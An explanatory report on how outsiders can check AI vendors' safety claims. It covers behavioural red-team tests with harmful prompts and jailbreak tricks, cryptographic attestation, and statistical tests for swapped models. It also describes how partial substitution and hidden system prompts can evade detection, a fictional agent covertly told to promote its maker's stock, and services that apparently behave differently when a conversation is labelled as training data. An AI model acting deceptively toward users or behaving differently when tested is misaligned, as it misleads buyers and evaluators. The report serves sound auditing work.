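# Checking AI vendors' safety claims: behavioural tests and cryptographic attestation

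## What vendors claim and what a check has to show

Companies that sell access to AI systems often advertise safety measures, such as a content filter, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests or a passed safety audit. Buyers usually reach the system over the internet and receive only its answers, so they cannot see directly whether these measures are in place. They can check in two broad ways. Behavioural testing means sending chosen inputs to the live service and studying what comes back. Attestation, along with some related cryptographic methods, means demanding signed or mathematical evidence of which program or model produced an answer. In 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, called for AI developers to make claims that outsiders could verify.

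A fictional product in Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* shows how hard it is for users to check a vendor's claims. A company named ALICE advertises its financial-advice agent, ALICE Finance Copilot, as fact-checked and neutral. When a user asks whether to buy ALICE's own stock, the agent answers that it is the best investment in the world and that the company's analysts expect tenfold returns within a year. The user doesn't know that ALICE has switched off the fact-checking program and given the agent standing instructions to promote ALICE stock, exaggerating if necessary. Sahara AI calls this misconfiguration undetectable. That slightly overstates the problem, since an answer this crude would make many people suspicious. But a subtler answer might not, and even a suspicious user could not tell whether the cause was the disabled fact-checking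 or the hidden instructions.

### The parts of a served system

The served system is everything that shapes an answer, and a safety component is any part that the vendor says makes the system safer. Safety can come from at least five places in the system, and customers can see some of them much better than others.

A safety-trained model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Customers who use an API, the interface through which their software sends requests, see only the name the vendor gives those weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All nine offer dated or versioned names. Only Anthropic's safety report named the fixed version it had evaluated, and some of the report's dangerous-capability figures were the highest results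 from several internal versions. None of the companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model producing an answer was the one described in the safety report.

The system prompt is text that the vendor places before the user's message to instruct the model, for example to recommend a licensed adviser or to act as a spokesperson for ALICE. Abraham and Bucknall left system prompts out of their measurements because outsiders cannot inspect the ones in production.

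A guardrail is a program or model, separate from the main model, that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Microsoft lists four points at which its guardrails can intervene: the user's input, an agent's proposed call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. Vendors differ in how much of this customers see. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documentation of four vendors. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Google lets customers set blocking thresholds by category of harm, OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers call separately, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers and flags refusals in the response. Customers see settings and refusals, but the filter runs on the vendor's machines. A model's guardrails can also depend on where the customer buys it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content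 filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, and that OpenAI's own API lacks that filter.

Tool permissions limit what an agent may do, such as which files it can open or which payments it can make. All four vendors in Ansari's comparison let developers declare an agent's tools in a structured form, so developers know the limits, but people who use the finished agent, such as ALICE's customers, generally do not.

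Routing is the choice of which model or path handles a request. Services in production already route some requests on safety grounds, according to *False Floors* (2026), yet none of Abraham and Bucknall's nine companies discloses the route in its API responses. Some platforms that resell many companies' models disclose more. Schmalbach (*Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs and found that Amazon Bedrock returns the name of the model its router picked, and OpenRouter returns the name of any fallback model. None of the eight provides a portable record of the whole path behind one answer. This can matter a good deal for safety, because OpenRouter may send a request to a fallback when the first provider declines it on content-moderation grounds, so one model may answer a request that another refused.

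### Six questions

"Fact-checked responses" sounds like one claim, but a buyer who wants to rely on it needs answers to six questions:

1. Is the component present?
2. Is it the named version?
3. Did it run on this answer?
4. Does it run on all traffic?
5. Does it work?
6. Is it still there next month?

ALICE could show an auditor that the fact-checker is on its server even though the checker is switched off. Ordinary products can also include safety features that aren't running. Under Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models, every developer can use adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech and other categories, but for Gemini 2.5 and later these filters are off by default. Google considers the models safe enough for most uses without them, and it keeps separate protections, such as those for child safety, always on. An app maker could therefore advertise the adjustable filters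 in a sales brochure without ever having turned them on.

Suppose ALICE turns its checker on but runs a weakened copy. The component is present and running, but it is not the version ALICE advertised. Even the correct model name does not guarantee the same behaviour. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested seven models through two routes each. With the same version and request settings, Claude Haiku 4.5's full output changed on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own API and on 2 of 70 through Amazon Bedrock. The passages it cited changed on 11 prompts and 1 prompt respectively. Its final label changed on 4 and 0, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison showed little about several of the other models because their output varied every time on both routes. One clear case is still enough to support the paper's conclusion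 that a validation record needs more than the model's name.

A guardrail can be in place and correctly built but fail to check a particular answer. Microsoft has warned developers that if the Azure content filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering and returns the normal success code. The only sign is an error message in one field of the response. If ALICE's checker behaved the same way, anyone who asked for advice during an outage of a few minutes would get it unchecked.

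It is harder to establish that a component covers all traffic, because it may run reliably on most requests and never on some particular group. Microsoft 365 lets organisations set a policy that stops its Copilot assistant from processing emails with a confidentiality label. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that in early 2026 a code error let Copilot Chat process labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts, while other folders appeared unaffected. Microsoft confirmed the bug, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026). An administrator who tested the policy on a labelled email in the inbox would probably have seen it work.

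How well the guardrail works also matters. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured two guardrails that anyone can download. Llama Guard 3, a content-safety model, caught 54% of the unsafe items in a set of chatbot conversations, and about four in ten of the items it flagged were safe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81% of the false items in a set of factual questions. If ALICE ran Loki on every answer, and it did as well on stock tips as on those questions, roughly one in five false items would still reach the customer.

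Finally, any of these answers can become out of date. ALICE might pass an audit in June and switch the checker off in July. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects behaviour and the vendor does not disclose it. They include a change of safety classifier even when the weights stay the same. A model's public name may not show that anything has changed. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a test result filed under that name could describe any of several models. DeepSeek published those changes, but only two of the nine companies explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

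Good answers don't prove that a component is working, either. ALICE's agent might well give a balanced reply about another company's bonds with the checker off, because the underlying model can produce one on its own. *Traccia* (2026) makes a similar point about commercial monitoring tools, which score outputs for toxicity or invented facts but do not establish that a guardrail was present. Products from Credo AI and Holistic AI record a company's guardrail policies through questionnaires that the company fills in itself, so they document what it intends. The paper presents a rival platform, so its assessment of competitors calls for some caution, though the limits of a self-reported questionnaire are clear. Even a buyer who cares only about good answers has reason to want more than a behavioural test, because a test covers only the questions the tester thought to ask, and people buy guardrails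 largely for the others.

### Careless, cost-cutting and deceptive vendors

How much a check proves also depends on how hard the vendor is trying to defeat it.

A careless vendor intends to run the component but fails to. The Copilot error seems to be an example. Customers reported it on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory of 3 February described the cause. Such a vendor isn't trying to deceive anyone who checks, so its logs and error messages are useful evidence, and an ordinary customer can find the fault by chance.

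A vendor can cut costs by secretly serving something cheaper than it sold. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to well-known models, and found that some sold one model while their outputs carried the fingerprint, a recognisable statistical pattern, of another. The researchers caution that a difference from the official service does not reveal its cause, and that even a fingerprint match does not establish what the operator intended. A vendor can also save money through compression, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision and can change its answers. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs each model. The missing information is not evidence that the other six are cheating, but their customers cannot rule it out from the documentation.

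ALICE is a deceptive vendor that knows its claim is false and can prepare for checks. It may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. It also controls the error field, the model name in the response and every log it hands over. A customer could therefore learn nothing from Microsoft's error field if ALICE used it, although the same field would be a reliable sign of an outage at an honest company.

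Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems while they are in use and judged that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. That readiness holds only if the company deploying the system cooperates. Ansari rated none of the twenty as adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. These are largely one person's judgements (a second rater re-scored seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five), but the drop from fifteen to none is too large for scoring error to explain.

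### Behavioural tests and attestation

In a behavioural test, a tester sends inputs to a service and draws conclusions from its outputs. The tester needs only ordinary access, and the result mainly indicates whether the system works for the inputs tried on the day of the test. For example, a tester could ask ALICE's agent a hundred questions with false premises and count how many it corrects. A low count would suggest that no competent checker is running. A high count would not show whether the checker or the model made the corrections.

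Attestation relies on two tools from cryptography. One is a hash, a short, fixed-length string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold identical copies of a huge program by comparing hashes. The hosting company Replicate already labels each version of a deployed model with a hash, which Abraham and Bucknall consider the strongest identifier in their sample. But Replicate itself reports the hash, so customers still have to trust that the company is running the version described by the label.

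A digital signature is a way to check who is vouching for a document. The signer uses a secret key to compute a mark on the document. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that document, and any later change makes the signature invalid.

An attestation is a signed statement of what code a machine loaded, usually identified by a hash. The signature comes from a key in the hardware, which the vendor cannot use to sign made-up statements. A remote customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one they expect, often computed from published code.

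If ALICE had to attest its fact-checking program, it could not switch the checker off or edit it without changing the hash. The hash would not show whether the checker catches a given falsehood, and Jin and colleagues warn against presenting such evidence as proof of safety. In their prototype, the hash also excludes the developer's instructions to the agent, which stay private, so ALICE could attest a working fact-checker and still tell its agent to promote the stock.

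## Testing a live service for its advertised safeguards

To test an advertised safeguard from outside, a tester turns the vendor's claim into prompts, sends them to the live service, grades the answers and calculates the failure rate. The tester then needs a baseline, such as the vendor's own figure, a rival product or the same model accessed another way. Small choices at each step can change the result considerably.

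For example, *The name is not the model* (2026), a single-author study, examines one alias, gemini-3.1-pro-preview. An alias is a model name that a vendor can point at different versions over time. The study accessed this one both directly through Google's own API and through the reseller OpenRouter. If the name determined the model's behaviour, the model would refuse harmful requests about equally often through both routes.

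### Prompts, settings and grading

The choice of prompts limits what the result can show. The test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection covering topics including hacking, fraud, hate speech and weapons. Using a public collection makes results comparable across studies, but developers have widely trained their models against AdvBench, so good behaviour on it may not carry over to requests the models have never seen. The test also placed a system prompt before each request that told the model to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful instructions, and labelled the conversation as training data. The rates therefore describe a model under pressure to comply, and an ordinary user's experience could be quite different.

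Both routes received identical text and the same limit on answer length. The two requests in each pair went out at the same time, so an update between batches could not explain a difference between the routes. Chance still affected the results, because language models pick their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, and neither route let the author make the random choices repeatable. When the author reran the experiment three days later, OpenRouter's total was again 57 acceptances out of 100, but 36 individual decisions had changed. Sending each prompt once therefore gives some information about the overall rate but very little about any one prompt.

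Grading caused the most trouble. At first, an answer counted as harmful only if it carried an explicit marker of acceptance. Every answer through OpenRouter carried a marker of acceptance or rejection, but 84 of 100 answers through Google were ordinary prose with no marker, so the grading program missed any harmful ones among them. Under this strict method, 57 of 100 answers through OpenRouter were graded harmful, compared with 6 of 99 through Google, which had blocked one request.

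The author then had eleven models from different companies read the full answers. By their median judgement, 57% of OpenRouter's answers were harmful and 12% of Google's. The change of method doubled Google's rate and cut the ratio of OpenRouter's rate to Google's from nearly 10 to about 5. All eleven models found OpenRouter's answers harmful more often than Google's, but as the author points out, models can share blind spots. For the human check, the author alone graded only 32 answers, and agreed with the panel on all of them.

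### The uncertainty in a rate

A second batch of 100 requests might easily have produced 52 harmful answers or 61. Testers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time. *The name is not the model* uses the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest textbook formula when a rate is close to zero or 100%. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

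(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 57 of 100, this comes to (0.589 ± 0.099) ÷ 1.038, or 47% to 66%. For Google's 12 harmful answers out of 99, it is 7% to 20%. The two ranges are far apart, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

Both routes received the same requests, so their results can also be compared request by request. The strict method counted 51 requests as accepted only through OpenRouter and none as accepted only through Google. If the routes behaved alike, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 51 going the same way is about one in a quadrillion. The split looks more one-sided than it was because the missing markers hid some of Google's acceptances. But they don't account for the gap between the routes, which the panel also found.

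Often a vendor's service will pass every test. If it fails on each request independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% failure rate and 300 requests, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 clean answers rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. (The Wilson formula gives a similar limit of 1.3%.) A service with a million such requests a day could fail on nearly ten thousand of them and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test.

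The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean answers, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The calculation assumes that the prompts resemble the traffic the buyer cares about. It also assumes that they are independent, so 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300.

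### One version label, several behaviours

A confidence interval covers luck in sampling. It does not cover changes to the service after the test. OpenRouter reported a dated version label for the Gemini alias, the kind of label that a safety report might cite to show exactly what its researchers had tested. The author sent the same 100 requests under this label several times in June 2026 and counted acceptances by the strict method:

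| Date | Acceptances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 11 June | 57 |
| 14 June | 57 |
| 19 June, first run | 35 |
| 19 June, second run | 39 |
| 23 June | 19 |

The final figure is far below the 47% to 66% calculated from the first run. With so few runs, the shape and cause of the decline are unclear. The cause could be new hidden instructions, a new filter, different weights, or a change in how OpenRouter divided requests among the machines that serve the model.

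That last possibility is serious, because OpenRouter offers at least two hosts for this model: Vertex, Google's cloud platform for businesses, and AI Studio, Google's service for developers. On 23 June the author sent the 100 requests to each host separately. Vertex accepted 27 of 100 and AI Studio accepted 2 of 99, though both returned the same version label. The author then sent 20 of the prompts five times to each host, and the average acceptance rates were 23% on Vertex and 2% on AI Studio. To check that the method was not creating gaps, the author also compared two batches sent through OpenRouter. Both had acceptance rates of about 19%, with nine prompts accepted only in the first batch and nine only in the second.

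The gap between OpenRouter and Google was much larger for less serious requests. On the 14 most serious, such as those about explosives or chemical weapons, OpenRouter accepted two and Google one. On the other 85, which included fraud, piracy and misinformation, OpenRouter accepted 55 and Google five. Fourteen requests are too few to establish that the two services are equally strict about the worst cases, but a regulator who tested only those would have missed the large difference on the rest.

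The author also tested whether Google's documented content filters caused the refusals. Google's API accepted 3 of 100 requests with all five adjustable filters explicitly switched off, and 4 of 80 at the default settings. The author concludes that the served model, not the filters, produced the refusals. But these filters are off by default on recent Gemini models, so they were probably off in both tests. The results support the narrower conclusion that something other than the adjustable filters refused these requests, which could have been the model or protections that Google does not let customers switch off. They provide little evidence of how well the filters work when a customer turns them on.

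The study has other limits, most of which the author acknowledges. It covers one alias through one router over twelve days. The host labels are OpenRouter's own, and the author could not confirm that they correspond to the Google services they name. The author also could not see what OpenRouter sent onward. If OpenRouter added instructions or changed a setting, one underlying model could have produced both sets of answers. On the Vertex host, relabelling conversations from training data to private cut acceptances from 24% to 4%, which is a warning that services may respond to signs of a test. The results still show that two quite different served systems were offered under one name, which is reason enough for a buyer to repeat a safety test on the route it plans to use. They don't show that Google ran two versions of the model, that anyone deceived customers, or how common such differences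 are.

### Field tests of announced safeguards

Journalists and researchers have tested several safeguards soon after vendors announced or launched them. One case involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had drawn worldwide anger for producing sexualised images of women and some children without their consent. On 14 January 2026, X, the social network through which many people use Grok, said it had added new restrictions (Desmarais, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, 2026).

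Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In invented scenarios, they told it that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, it complied in 29 of 43 attempts.

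The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. This makes the result much more useful because it shows that a commercial system could recognise and refuse these requests.

It is less clear whether Grok improved between the two batches. Its compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the Wilson intervals (70% to 90% and 53% to 80%) overlap. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. Some prompts also followed up on earlier ones in the same conversation, so the attempts were not fully independent. X and xAI did not respond to questions about whether they had changed anything between the batches.

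X had promised to stop Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X, with further restrictions in unspecified places where such images are illegal. Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images. The failures came from the chatbot, which the promise about public posts did not clearly cover. The test is therefore strong evidence that Grok had not stopped making such images, but much weaker evidence that X broke its promise. Nobody could properly test the further restrictions without knowing which places X meant.

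A medical study tested a visible safeguard in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The safeguard is a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American telephone service. OpenAI designed the product to send users there in high-risk situations, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

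The banner appeared inconsistently. In one case, a 27-year-old reported thoughts of an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, even though those results did not make the patient any safer.

These 224 responses carry less information than 224 independent ones would, because versions of the same description tended to get the same result. If the 14 descriptions are treated as the sample, the Wilson interval for the share that triggers the banner runs from 12% to 55%. Even 55% would be low for a suicide safeguard. Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that the banner appeared less often when a patient had identified a method, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the banner is inconsistent. It appeared for one of the six descriptions with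 a method and three of the eight without.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users under 18 that notifies parents about dangerous conversations. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* quotes a company representative as saying that OpenAI employees review all flagged content before the company notifies parents, which it aims to do within an hour. The one-hour target makes this commitment unusually easy to check.

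The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's teen mode with more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after the launch, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, Fowler (2026) writes for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Other protections worked better, and ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay.

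Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two alerts in 450 prompts is a misleading rate, because a parent needs one alert about a worrying conversation, not one for every message in it. The number of accounts is a better guide. If a dozen accounts count as independent trials, the absence of any alert makes a true alert rate above about 22% unlikely. OpenAI's objection could matter if the accounts were not properly linked. If they were, a parent who relied on these alerts would have been badly misled.

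### Which component refused?

All of these tests measure what the whole system did. A claim about a particular component is harder to check, because several components can produce the same result. The customer may see the same refusal whether it came from the model's safety training, an instruction in the system prompt, a guardrail that blocked the question, or one that blocked the answer.

Sometimes a customer can't tell whether the system refused on purpose. Grok failed to produce the requested image in 24 of the Reuters reporters' 98 attempts, but it sent a message calling the request inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it did not reply, returned a generic error or made pictures of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. Reuters could not always establish why. An overloaded server might also fail to reply, so a tester who attributed all 24 failures to a safeguard could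 overstate its success.

When safeguards overlap, one can disappear unnoticed. If the fictional vendor ALICE used a model that already refused nearly all requests for help with fraud, it could switch off its fraud filter and test results would barely change. To detect the loss, a tester would need requests that the filter blocks but the model doesn't refuse, and outsiders rarely know which those are. Customers can compare results with a filter on and off only if they control it.

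A tester learns more from a failure than from a refusal. If ALICE's agent gives detailed help with a fraud, then every component that should have prevented it was missing, switched off or ineffective on that request. That disproves a claim that the service blocks all such requests, but it doesn't prove that the filter was off, because a running filter can also miss things. The missing parental alerts also have more than one possible explanation. According to OpenAI, software first detects possible harm, trained staff then review the case, and the company contacts parents who have not opted out if it finds signs of acute distress. The software may have missed the conversations, or the staff may have reviewed them and decided they didn't warrant an alert.

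A model's stated reasons for refusing may not reveal the actual cause. In *The name is not the model*, the model cited a "strict refusal" rule in about one in ten refusals through the AI Studio host, 139 of 190 through Google's own API and none of 227 through the Vertex host. The system prompt supplied for the test contained no such rule. Google may have added a hidden instruction that the model was repeating, or the model may have learned the rule in training or made it up. The differences between routes point towards a hidden instruction, but the model paraphrased and renumbered the rule from one answer to the next, which would be odd if it were copying a fixed text. Testing from outside could not establish which explanation was correct.

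Some responses do hint at which component produced them. When the author sent a request about a biological weapon, OpenRouter returned a written refusal, but Google's API returned no model answer because the platform had blocked the request, so something outside the model had evidently intervened. The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health is a clearer sign because ordinary text from the model would not look like it. Researchers can sometimes identify a component without such clues. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, could tell which of several known open-source guardrails an agent used.

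## Detecting swapped models and services that recognise tests

Safety test results apply to the model that the testers used. If the fictional vendor ALICE publishes good results for one model but serves its customers another, the results are of little use to them. Serving a different model, or a compressed version, under the advertised name is called model substitution.

Testing a model through an unofficial service can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Real Money, Fake Models* compared official services with three shadow APIs, the unofficial resellers described earlier. The researchers sent harmful requests, disguised with known tricks for bypassing safety training, and had a judge model score how harmful the answers were. With one trick, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's own API and about 0.67 through each reseller, so anyone who tested it only through a reseller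 would have underestimated the official model's risk. With another trick, GPT-5-mini scored 0.01 through OpenAI and 0.05 through one reseller.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A service can claim to run any model, so testers compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of that model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to the trusted copy, such as Meta's published Llama weights running on the tester's own machine. Even two copies of the same model give different answers by chance, so the test checks whether the service's answers differ from the trusted copy's by more than each system's answers differ among themselves.

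Gao and colleagues measure this with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

P is the range of answers the trusted copy gives, with their probabilities, and Q is the same for the service. The letters p and p′ stand for two separate answers from the trusted copy, and q and q′ for two from the service. E means the average over many such pairs. The function k scores how similar two answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or fragment of a word) and scales the result. Answers to different prompts score zero.

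Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the service match at 14, and an answer from the copy and one from the service match at 9. Before scaling, the MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both ran the same model, the three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero. Two different models could also score zero if they combined the same words differently, because this k compares each position separately.

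With a limited number of answers, chance alone will push the measured MMD away from zero, and a permutation test estimates by how much. The tester pools all the answers, shuffles the labels "service" and "trusted copy", recalculates the MMD and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the models are the same, the labels are arbitrary, so the real MMD should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an MMD at least as large as the real one. For example, if 12 shuffles in 1,000 do, the p-value is about 0.012. Testers often report a difference when the p-value is below 0.05, which gives a false alarm for about one honest service in twenty.

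A test also needs statistical power, the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues had models continue Wikipedia passages, using 25 prompts with an average of ten answers per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4% on five Llama and Mistral models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). In a separate experiment with 13 models, it detected every swap except some within the Llama family. Its power to tell the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter one was 75%, so it would miss a downgrade from the larger model to the smaller one time in four.

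The researchers then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies served Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed and every Together AI endpoint passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication. A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. Possible causes include compression, a watermark and a wrongly implemented setting.

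Tests that need a trusted copy of the model are seriously limited, because only the vendor has the weights of a closed model such as GPT or Claude. A tester can use the official API as the reference when checking a reseller, or compare the official API's current answers with its earlier ones. Neither comparison shows whether the official API is serving the model described in the vendor's safety report.

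### Compression and partial substitution

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well methods for detecting swapped models work when a provider makes the substitution hard to notice. They trained text classifiers, programs that learn to sort text by its source, to distinguish models' output from that of their own compressed versions. Accuracy was near 50%, about the same as guessing. Statistical testing did not do much better. On smaller models its power was below 0.2, meaning it missed more than four in five substitutions.

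When the provider used the substitute for only 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%. Its false-alarm rate was also 5%, so it was about as likely to flag an honest provider as one cheating in this way. A 20% share is large for a safety claim, because one request in five would go to a model that the published evaluation did not cover.

These figures are much lower than the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported. Both results can be right, because the test's power depends on the model, the kind of compression and the number of answers. But a buyer can't generalise from the higher figure.

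Log probabilities can make the comparison more precise. Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of a few of these probabilities, which give a tester more information than the chosen token alone. But many services don't return them, and Cai and colleagues found that honest providers running the same model can report different values because their software and hardware differ. A tester who allows for that variation may also fail to detect a lightly compressed model.

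The figures above come from the first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (April 2025), whose abstract called detection "difficult". The revised abstract calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and concludes that ordinary variation in production makes log probabilities ineffective for detection. That assessment is fair for the results on compression and partial substitution, but too harsh for complete swaps between unrelated models, which several tests detect nearly every time.

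### Ordinary questions and tool choices

Repeating an odd prompt ten times could alert a provider to the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The prompts can be ordinary user questions. The trusted copy answers each prompt many times, and the tester scores its answers and the service's answer by how unexpected their words are given the trusted copy's predictions. The tester then finds the percentile of the service's score among the copy's scores.

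If the service runs the same model, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch together, the service is probably running something else. With the same number of API requests, this test had more statistical power than the MMD test in every scenario the researchers tried, including compression, further training, hidden instructions that weaken safety, and complete replacement. Scoring the answers requires the trusted copy's internal probabilities, so the method suits models with published weights.

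*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which tools a model picks rather than the text it writes. The tester offers an agent several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, asks it to schedule a meeting and records its choice. Models have stable preferences among such tools, apparently from their training. A full audit runs 20 such tasks 50 times each, applies a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) permutation test to the choices and costs less than a dollar.

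AgentProv, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test each told apart all 630 pairs that can be formed from 36 models, so AgentProv's advantage is its lower rate of false alarms. Wang and colleagues added system prompts of different lengths to five models without changing their weights, and the table shows how often each test then wrongly reported a different model.

| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
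|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 5 tokens | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| About 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Fifteen trials on five models is a small sample, but the Wilson intervals for AgentProv (1% to 30%) and Model Equality Testing (42% to 85%) do not overlap. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues compared token counts on 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% did not match the model's official template. Some of these appeared to add hidden system prompts.

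Whether such an alarm is false depends on the claim being checked. An accusation of model substitution would be wrong, because the provider has not swapped the weights. But a system prompt can make a service less safe without changing the weights, as ALICE's secret instruction to promote its own stock did. AgentProv could easily pass that service, while a test of the service's wording would be more likely to flag it. A buyer who wants to know whether a service still matches the one an evaluator tested may prefer the more sensitive test and treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions.

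Partial substitution can still go undetected. AgentProv detected GPT-4o-mini replacing GPT-4o when the genuine model answered 40% of requests, but not when it answered half. With GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4, it detected the swap when the genuine model answered 30% of requests, but not 40%. A provider could therefore send half its traffic to a cheaper model and still pass. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a newer method that aims to estimate the share of requests a reseller diverts, which would be more useful to a buyer than a pass or fail.

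### What resellers serve

*Real Money, Fake Models* found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. It tested eight models through each of three popular services and compared the answers with a library of model fingerprints. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small model with published weights.

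The team checked its tools on endpoints where it knew which model was running. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of swaps. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% error rate, about one of 24 honest endpoints would be wrongly flagged, so this error rate cannot explain eleven flagged endpoints.

The eleven may not all have been attempts to save money. Four matched a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller would gain little from that. Careless routing or confusion between closely related fingerprints could explain these matches. The team chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the results are not an estimate for resellers in general.

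Ordinary benchmarks can miss a swap. At one service, the endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers ran both models themselves on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%, so a buyer who tested only with GPQA would have had little reason to suspect a swap. The gap was much wider on a mathematics competition, where the models scored 14.4% and 3.3%.

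A service can pass a fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the model developer's own service. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy on medical examination questions fell from 84% through Google to about 37% through each reseller. The researchers could not determine the cause from the answers.

### Vendors that recognise a test

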